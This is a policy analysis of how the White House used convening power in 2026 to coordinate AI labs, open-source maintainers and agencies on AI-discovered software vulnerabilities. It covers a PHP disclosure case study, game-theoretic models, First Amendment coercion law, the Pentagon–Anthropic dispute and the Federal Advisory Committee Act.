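# White House convening power and the security of advanced AI

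## The parties and the security problem they share

Convening power is the ability to get independent parties to meet and coordinate through an invitation they are free to refuse. In 2026 the White House used it on a fast-growing problem. AI models had become very good at finding flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power companies run on, and the people who could fix those flaws worked for many different employers, or for none.

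An attacker can use such a flaw, called a vulnerability, to steal data or take over a machine until someone removes the flaw with a patch, which is a change to the code. The models that matter most are frontier models, those at or near the most capable level yet built. The companies that develop them, called AI labs, include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. A lab can find flaws in software it does not own, but it cannot patch that software or make anyone install the patch. For the most part, the White House cannot order either step.

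### What each party holds and lacks

The labs have the models that can find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, states that the company and about 50 partner organisations found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks. They used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Models can also draft patches, but someone who knows the code still has to check them. In one study, about half of the AI-written patches failed; Bressers (2026) interviewed a co-author in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

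Whoever maintains a program decides what changes go into its official copy. For commercial software that is the company that sells it, and for open-source software, which anyone may use and change, it is a maintainer who is often unpaid. Hospitals, banks and telecommunications companies depend on open-source code, as the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* points out, and the people who maintain it are short of time. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes "a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors" who handle security for PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. One of them has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict.

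The operator must then install the patch. For critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, banking and hospitals whose failure would endanger the country), the operator in the US is usually a private company. The federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not yet one of them. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that operators in those sectors can get incident response, security software and threat intelligence from the government, often free. Many operators lack the staff to use any of this help. Otto (2026) reports in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* that the signatories of an open letter of 27 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, asked for "tools, funding, and hands-on support" for infrastructure organisations with small budgets.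 The shortage is real, although several of the signatories sell such tools.

Federal agencies have intelligence about attackers but only limited legal authority. The government's civilian cyberdefense agency can issue binding directives to other civilian agencies about their networks, but it has no such power over the volunteers who maintain PHP.

Foundations have money and no product to sell. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public funder, paid for a security audit of PHP in 2024. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that employs several of the language's developers, announced a security team with a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project. These funders aren't entirely separate from industry, since Anthropic has a partnership with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort bug reports.

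### The federal offices

Seven offices come up repeatedly in this report. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, describes most of their roles in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, its guide from June 2026.

- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from inside the White House and reportedly led much of the drafting of the president's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity.
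- The National Security Council is the president's in-house body for national security policy, though it has no assigned role under that order.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science, and its director is one of the officials whom agencies consult on testing models' cyber capabilities.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs cyber defense for most of the civilian government and coordinates guidance across the 16 sectors.
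- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects classified networks, and its director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The Treasury, long responsible for the security of the banking sector, leads the new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their makers.

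The agencies' capacities do not closely match their responsibilities. When Horizon wrote, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. ONCD had only a few dozen people, and some of its AI staff had just left. The Treasury had money and a forceful secretary, Scott Bessent, but was new to AI work. CAISI had the existing relationships with the labs, but its future was uncertain.

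### One flaw, from discovery to publication

People who find vulnerabilities usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer privately, the maintainer prepares a patch, and everyone who knows keeps quiet until users can install it. This period of silence is called an embargo. A PHP flaw that became public on 21 October 2026 went through every stage of this procedure but stalled at several.

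If a web request used up its memory allowance at a particular moment, the flaw could cause PHP to leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker with no password could exploit the resulting corruption to run code on the server. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs in 2024 while repairing a different problem from that year's audit, but nobody had a working attack. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not choose, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

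On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under a programme that OpenAI runs for open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* identifies the model that Calif used as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), one of the people who handled the response says that Calif had a small exploit running, and that once the PHP team saw it, everyone agreed it was real.

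Confirmation usually takes longer. Between 1 July and mid-October, the same team worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, and published 15 vulnerabilities. The people who write the patches spend hours on each bad report.

This patch took 71 days from Calif's report. The same faulty pattern could occur in many places in the code, and missing one would have meant another release. The three developers whom Barnes credits with the fix could set aside their other work because the PHP Foundation pays them full-time. This supports the case for funding that Quintin (2026) makes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, although it doesn't quite fit Quintin's statement that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers working in their free time.

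The patch then had to reach PHP's users, most of whom get PHP from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or ready-made software images rather than from the source code the PHP project publishes. Each distributor had to prepare its own version under embargo. OpenAI and the security company Wiz called large cloud hosts where the PHP team had no direct contacts. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, prepared rules to block the attack. Private companies can do some convening themselves. Barnes's account of who called whom includes no government agency, and OpenAI describes itself as the leader of the coalition.

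They could not hold the embargo, however. On 20 October the identifiers of the flaw and of a related one due to be fixed in the same release began circulating online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), and the PHP team moved the release forward by a day. Chainguard, one of the distributors with early access, then released patched images more than six hours before everyone else, which let attackers study the fix while other users waited. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) cites an exploitation attempt that Amazon recorded four days before the patches, so at least one attacker may not have needed to see the fix.

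Installing the update was messier still. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported that nearly 70 percent of websites needed it on release day. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, CISA issued an alert, and some operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions the project no longer supports. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Even so, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded nine days later that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

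The technical details are normally published last, usually by a deadline, because a maintainer under no time pressure can leave a flaw open for years. The convention has been 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. If a patch arrives first, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after it before publishing full details. The PHP repair would have overrun the extended deadline by almost four weeks, although Anthropic may allow more time for exceptionally complex repairs.

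Sometimes a flaw becomes public before a patch is available. A third PHP flaw became public on 23 October and still had no patch on 19 November, when *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one was coming. Users could protect themselves in the meantime by changing a setting, if they knew about it.

### Why discovery outruns repair

A model that finds a vulnerability has to work out how a program fails, which is most of what an attacker needs to know. A patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, see what changed and build an attack on machines that have not updated. AI has made this much faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now build such attacks from scattered public hints, so embargoes protect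 less than they used to. This is a reason to shorten disclosure deadlines, but maintainers' workload is a reason to lengthen them, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic's running count of its reports to open-source projects is the best measure of the gap. A message on the Openwall security mailing list preserves the May figures (Openwall, 2026), and Anthropic published the November figures on its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

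| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the backlog tripled. The reported flaws came from a much larger pool of candidates, which totaled 37,966 by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these candidates and confirmed that 94 percent of those reviewed were real.

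In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still inside their 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the flaws reported by 22 May, which were all past 90 days by November. Even if all 629 patches belonged to that group, about 60 percent of it would remain without a known fix. Some of those reports will have been false alarms, since Anthropic had sent many without outside review, and it later removed duplicates from its totals. False alarms and duplicates seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

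Outsiders can fairly question these figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word. Anthropic's public ledger now holds a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding the company has reported or plans to report, so anyone can check the details against it once they are public. VulnCheck, a security company, made its own count from the ledger and calculated that five months into the project only 9.8 percent of findings had reached a maintainer.

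Vulnerabilities get fixed much faster when one organisation owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of an Anthropic scanning tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with a weaker model, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their repairing their own software. Most of the delay therefore seems to arise when a flaw passes from one organisation to another. More money for maintainers would help with one of those handoffs, but it would do little for the 758,000 addresses running versions of PHP that the project no longer supports.

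*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed in June, addresses the handoffs mainly through the clearinghouse, whose job includes setting priorities for repair and distributing patches. The order's only provision on grants is for AI that detects vulnerabilities, though detection already finds more vulnerabilities than the other stages can handle.

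### White House steps in 2026

- April: Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent question the heads of AI and technology companies about model security. Bessent calls in the chief executives of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announces Mythos.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up the clearinghouse and a voluntary framework for early government access to models, and rules out reading its framework as a licensing requirement.
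- June: a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, covers AI in the national security agencies.
- By late August: the clearinghouse exists, under the name Gold Eagle.
- 29 September: companies sign the White House accord, a two-page voluntary document on frontier model safety.
- October: the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, follows.

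## What convening power is, and how it differs from command and pressure

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that US presidents get little done by giving orders. The people whose help they need have their own authority, jobs to protect and ideas about what those jobs require. A president has to convince them that they should do what the White House wants for their own reasons. Neustadt examined three occasions when a president did command, including Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and treated each as a damaging last resort after persuasion had failed.

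Neustadt argues that a president's order is enough by itself only under five conditions: it is certain that the president gave it, its meaning is clear, it is public, the recipients have the means to obey, and they accept the president's right to give it. Orders to fix software flaws usually fail the last two conditions. OpenAI cannot install a patch on a hospital's computers, and a volunteer who maintains PHP has no obligation to obey the president.

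Persuasion in Neustadt's sense is more forceful than an invitation, since it includes bargaining with vetoes, appointments and budgets. Presidents may also persuade less often than Neustadt thought. George Edwards, in *The Strategic President* (2009), concluded that they seldom change minds and mostly exploit agreement that already exists. If Edwards is right, a White House meeting should help most when the parties are already somewhat inclined to cooperate, and little when they aren't.

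### What "free to refuse" means

In the definition of convening power, "independent" excludes agencies that take orders from the White House. "Coordinate" means that at least one party changes what it does based on what the others will do, so a briefing alone does not qualify.

Freedom to refuse is harder to define. A workable test is whether saying no leaves a party no worse off than if nobody had asked. A party that refuses may miss what the meeting offered, such as information or time with officials, but it should not lose a contract, a licence or fair treatment it already had.

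The same invitation can be easy or hard to refuse depending on who sends it. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks. A Treasury bureau supervised many of those banks, so few chief executives would stay away, however politely he asked. An invitation from the White House cyber office, which supervises no banks, is much easier to turn down.

| Instrument | What the government uses | What refusal costs a company | Example |
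|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | An invitation | Whatever the meeting offered | The budget office's AI meeting of March 2026 |
| Regulation | A legal duty | Penalties set by law | The rule that banks report serious cyber incidents within 36 hours |
| Spending | Money with conditions | The money | Grants for AI that detects vulnerabilities |
| Procurement | Contract terms | The sale | The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of AI it buys |
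| Jawboning | Informal pressure | Anything from bad publicity to retaliation | The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic |

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private party to do what the government has not legally required. Much of it is lawful. A president may criticise a company in public, and the company may comply to avoid further criticism. In practice officials combine convening, command and pressure, and a company invited to a friendly meeting may also be bidding for a contract with the same department.

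### Agreements made under threat of legislation

Companies sometimes adopt voluntary measures because they expect a law if they don't. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million, and the company thinks it has a 40 percent chance of passing. The company should accept voluntary measures costing up to $40 million if doing so prevents the law. It will accept less if the threat is weaker, and with no threat it will do only what already suits it.

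In an industry of several companies, a company that contributes nothing to a voluntary effort also escapes the law if the effort succeeds in heading it off. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. The programme then had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short, and King and Lenox suspected that it attracted companies wanting to look better than they were.

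An invitation becomes coercive when it carries a penalty only for companies that refuse, because refusing then leaves a company worse off than if it had never been invited. A threat of legislation does not by itself make an invitation coercive, since the law would bind companies whether they attended or declined.

In 2026, the threat of AI legislation from the White House looked weak. The June executive order had already disclaimed licensing. The September accord between the White House and AI companies refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). By Segerson and Miceli's logic, a threat this weak would produce only promises that take little effort to keep, unless companies feared Congress or the courts more than they feared the president.

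### Why an invitation might change behavior

An invitation doesn't change anyone's legal duties or add to anyone's budget. The argument that it can still change behavior has five premises, each open to challenge.

A meeting creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Two labs may each be willing to delay publishing details of a flaw, yet each may hold back from committing because it doubts the other. Saying in the same room that they are willing removes some of that doubt. But participants learn only what the others say, and a lab that plans to publish early has every reason to sound as willing to wait as one that plans to keep its word.

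Rivals who want to cooperate also have to agree on how. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, which had no advantage except being the obvious choice. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Disclosure deadlines of 30, 45 and 90 days are all workable, and a White House proposal could make one of them the obvious choice. This helps when the parties care more about agreeing than about which deadline they choose. But a maintainer with no staff and a lab with thousands of findings care a great deal about the deadline, and the proposal easiest for everyone to accept may be the weakest.

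Political cover is a more personal benefit. A chief executive who spends money on other people's software can tell the board that the president asked for it. But a company that wanted to do no more could also use an official's words as cover. After the September signing, Basu reports, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

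The fourth premise is access. Companies come because attending gives them time with officials, perhaps some intelligence about attackers, and a chance to be heard before anyone writes a rule. But access appeals most to those who want to sell something or shape a rule. It does less for an unpaid maintainer, who mainly needs fewer bad reports and more time.

An invitation can also signal future rules. If officials use a meeting to discuss outside audits, a sensible company will start preparing for them. But officials can change their minds, and a new administration may not follow through. A company may also conclude the opposite, that the government is holding a meeting because it has decided against a rule.

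These objections narrow the argument to cases where the parties gain from cooperating, can see whether others have cooperated, and hesitate mainly because they lack the confidence to go first.

### Two labs decide whether to share

A small example makes those conditions exact. Two labs have each found flaws in software that both depend on. Each must decide whether to share its findings with the other, without knowing what the other will choose. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's. The numbers are invented to show the structure of the problem.

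| | Lab B shares | Lab B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both labs do best if both share. But a lab that shares alone gets nothing, while its rival takes its findings and keeps its own advantage. Let *p* be the probability that Lab A assigns to Lab B sharing. Then:

- Sharing is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* to Lab A.
- Holding back is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.
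- Sharing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

If Lab A puts the probability at 50 percent, sharing is worth 2 and holding back is worth 2.5, so it holds back. If a meeting raises its estimate to 70 percent, sharing is worth 2.8 and holding back is worth 2.7, so it shares. The meeting changes Lab A's decision by changing its estimate, without any official offering money or threatening anyone.

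Game theorists disagree about whether talk should change that belief. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that in games like this one, each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself. Even if Lab A plans to hold back, it gets 3 rather than 2 if Lab B shares. Lab A would therefore promise to share in either case, so Lab B should learn nothing from the promise. Gary Charness tested this objection in an experiment, reported in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), and found that messages helped players reach the better outcome when they sent them before choosing. The players were students playing for small sums, and AI companies may behave differently, but the result suggests that talk can affect what players do even when theory predicts that it won't.

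Now suppose that holding back alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because one lab can sell protection against flaws that its rival's customers still have. The expected value of holding back is then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Sharing would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Each lab therefore holds back even when it is certain that the other will share, and both end up with 2 instead of 4. A meeting without sanctions can't change this, however much trust it creates.

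A penalty for holding back could repair this. If the penalty were 1.5, sharing would be the better choice once *p* rose above one half, and confidence would matter again. Repetition can partly substitute for a penalty. Suppose each lab shares until the other holds back, and then never shares again. A lab that holds back gains 1 in that round (5 rather than 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 rather than 4). Each lab then has reason to keep sharing if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round after each one. This is a reason to prefer standing bodies to single meetings, although repetition helps only if each lab can tell when the other has held something back.

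Which game the labs are playing depends on what they share. A finding about someone else's software quickly loses value if a rival can make it too. In the PHP case, OpenAI and Calif reported the same flaw on the same day, so neither would have gained much by keeping quiet. But a lab that alone publishes an account of its own model's failures could lose customers, while its rivals read the account without publishing their own. That looks closer to the version of the game in which a lab that holds back alone gets 5.

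### A meeting and a ceremony

On 11 March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, convened federal cybersecurity leaders and technology companies at the Eisenhower Executive Office Building to discuss AI for cyber defense. According to OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* (2026), staff from a few agencies described how they used AI, the group discussed common obstacles, and the companies then demonstrated products for monitoring networks, hunting for intruders and investigating attacks.

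OMB called this a convening, and the companies could presumably have declined, but it barely qualifies under the stricter definition. The agencies were not independent of the White House, and OMB already had authority over how they buy and run technology. The companies were independent, but they had come to show products to potential customers. The official takeaways included faster procurement and security approval for new tools, and a recommendation that agencies first fix basics such as knowing what equipment they have. These conclusions are reasonable, but OMB recorded no commitments and named none of the companies. On this evidence, the meeting was market research with some shared learning, though it may still have been useful.

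The signing ceremony of 29 September is a harder case. The leaders of six independent companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (which Basu lists as xAI) and Nvidia, sat at one table with Trump, who called the accord "morally binding". If the companies settled the text beforehand, most of the coordination happened in drafting, but announcing the accord at a ceremony still had an effect. Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies matter because everyone present sees everyone else taking part. After the signing, each company knew that its rivals had accepted the same text in front of cameras, and knew that its rivals knew this too.

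That makes the ceremony part of a convening, provided the companies could have refused. If a company had stayed away, reporters would have noticed and asked why. A threat to the company's contracts would fail the test, but this kind of embarrassment doesn't, because a company isn't already entitled to favourable coverage.

### When an invitation becomes coercion

US courts have distinguished persuasion from coercion mostly in cases about speech, because the First Amendment bars the government from suppressing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) says officials may "convince" private parties but may not "coerce" them in order to punish or suppress views the officials dislike.

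In the founding case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable and asked for their cooperation. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but its notices reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The Supreme Court held that this was informal censorship despite the polite wording, because distributors would have understood that prosecution might follow.

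*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the rule to a regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. A unanimous Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Sotomayor (2024) quoted *Bantam Books* on the "threat of invoking legal sanctions and other means of coercion". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, she drew from the older case the principle that officials may not do indirectly what the law bars them from doing directly.

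Courts look at the whole exchange to decide whether an official moved from persuasion to coercion, including the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. Vullo's power over insurers was an important factor in her case. By the same reasoning, a request from a bank supervisor deserves more suspicion than the same request from ONCD.

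The NRA did not win its case, even though the Supreme Court agreed with it on the principle. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the Court had assumed the allegations were true because the lower court had dismissed the suit before anyone tested them. In 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, dismissed *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* again, holding that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A company that gives in to pressure may therefore wait years for a ruling and still receive nothing.

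*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) came closer to ordinary contact between government and technology companies. Two states and five social media users sued over officials' requests that platforms remove posts about Covid-19 and elections, and a lower court restricted several agencies' contacts with the platforms, including CISA's. Before the Supreme Court ruled, The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* predicted that the case would be weaker than the NRA's because the officials had less direct power to punish platforms than Vullo had over insurers, and because the users would struggle to show a continuing injury. The Court threw out the restrictions by six votes to three because no plaintiff had shown a sufficient link between the officials' requests and a likely future harm, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

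Officials may meet companies and ask them for things, and an outsider harmed by the result will find it hard to prove that the request caused the harm. The law on government pressure covers explicit threats by powerful regulators more reliably than hints from people who might influence a regulator later. It also mainly protects speech, so a lab pressed by an official to hand over a list of software flaws might have to rely on other protections, such as its right to a hearing before the government penalises it.

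### The Department of War and Anthropic

All of these protections came up in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The dispute began in procurement, with an agreement worth up to $200 million that the department awarded Anthropic in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department had worked under such limits without complaint. That autumn the department asked for a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

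On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the department. Hegseth said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can compel companies to fill government orders, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

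Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

Officials and a lab's leaders sat down to discuss AI safety on 24 February, but the meeting fails the test for a convening because Hegseth threatened to forbid other customers to buy from the lab if it refused. A buyer can always walk away from a seller whose terms it dislikes, but this threat went well beyond the loss of a sale.

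Judge Rita Lin drew a similar distinction on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), writing that the department was free to choose its AI vendor but had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin relied partly on *Vullo* to reject the government's argument that a contract dispute involved no protected speech. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing it was owed and had misused the procurement law it cited, which concerns sabotage by adversaries. The timing also counted against the government. Officials first raised a supply chain risk after the disagreement became public, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, his under secretary wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

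The government has a serious counterargument. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, accepted a version of this argument on 25 September, when it voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

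Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department will need new versions. They also concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

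The two courts disagree about motive, but they judged different measures. Lin's finding is most persuasive on the broad bans, because a department that had merely lost confidence in Claude would not need to stop contractors from using it for unrelated civilian work. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain, where a buyer's distrust deserves more deference. Even so, its reading gives officials strong leverage. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

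Both rulings stood in November. Lin's decision against the first designation was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), while the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in place. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Its central complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because the court had reversed rulings in the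 executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

The White House convened Anthropic even after banning it. On 17 April, with two lawsuits under way, Amodei and senior officials discussed working together on the company's Mythos model. Each side had something the other needed. But trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. A company with large federal contracts may now hesitate to turn down even a harmless invitation.

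The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives officials no obvious way to punish a company for declining a White House meeting, because declining is not manipulating a product. A cautious general counsel might still advise going. Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after that court ruled against it. The timing doesn't prove why it signed, and Amodei had long argued for stronger safety measures. But once officials have punished one refusal, outsiders can no longer easily tell whether a company accepted the next invitation willingly or out of fear.

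## The law on giving advice and sharing security information

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can give agencies tasks and deadlines and tell officials to invite outsiders to help, but it cannot by itself make a private company do anything. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled six to three that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one.

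An executive order can bind companies when a statute authorizes it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as any president can do with a predecessor's order.

Executive Order 14409 stays within these limits. In the White House's published text, agency heads "shall" act within 30 or 60 days, while AI companies and infrastructure operators take part only voluntarily. Because the Constitution leaves spending to Congress, the order tells the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have money available and makes everything else subject to appropriations. Nobody can sue to enforce its deadlines. The Treasury had until 2 July to form the vulnerability clearinghouse, and the White House announced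 it on 14 July, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

### When a meeting becomes an advisory committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) may apply when officials invite outsiders to advise them. Congress passed it in 1972, partly out of concern that industry groups were advising agencies in private. It covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless all the members are federal officers or employees.

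The leading case on what counts as such a group is *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993). President Clinton had created a task force on health care reform, made up of cabinet secretaries and White House advisers and led by Hillary Clinton. A working group under it consisted of about 300 government employees, some 40 temporary ones and an unknown number of consultants. The doctors' association sued for access, arguing that the first lady was not a government employee and that the task force therefore had to meet in public.

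The D.C. Circuit held that she counted as one for this purpose, so the task force was exempt. It did not have enough information to decide whether the working group was a FACA committee, so it sent that question back to the trial court with a test. A FACA committee has, in large measure, "an organized structure, a fixed membership, and a specific purpose", and it gives advice as a group, not as a collection of individuals. A consultant who attends once is not a member, but one who attends regularly and participates fully may be, even if the official list doesn't include them.

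The same court narrowed that last point in *In re Cheney* (2005), a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. It held that outsiders turn a group of officials into an advisory committee only if they have a vote in, or a veto over, the group's decisions, and not merely by attending and talking.

If FACA does apply, the agency has to follow a set procedure:

- It files a charter before the committee first meets, and renews it every two years if the committee is to continue.
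- It picks members whose points of view are fairly balanced.
- It announces each meeting in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead.
- It assigns a federal officer to approve the agenda, attend, and end the meeting if necessary.
- It lets the public attend and read the papers, unless it formally closes the meeting on a recognised ground such as protecting classified information.

Outsiders can give the government security advice under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). CISA chartered its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee this way, with at least two meetings a year (CISA, 2023). But FACA committees must normally announce their meetings two weeks ahead, which makes them badly suited to emergencies, even though agencies may shorten the notice in exceptional circumstances.

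FACA sets no fines, but courts can order an agency to release papers and occasionally impose stronger remedies. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Atlanta barred the Interior Department from using a scientific panel's report on the Alabama sturgeon, because the department had ignored FACA when it set up the panel.

### Meetings that fall outside the law

Much of what the White House does with AI companies probably falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). According to a CISA FAQ (2024), meetings tend to trigger FACA when they happen regularly, with the same organisations, to seek consensus advice. Briefings don't trigger it, and neither does advice that an expert gives as an individual. Federal regulations also exempt groups whose work is mainly operational, such as carrying out a decision, if a statute or the president has authorised that work.

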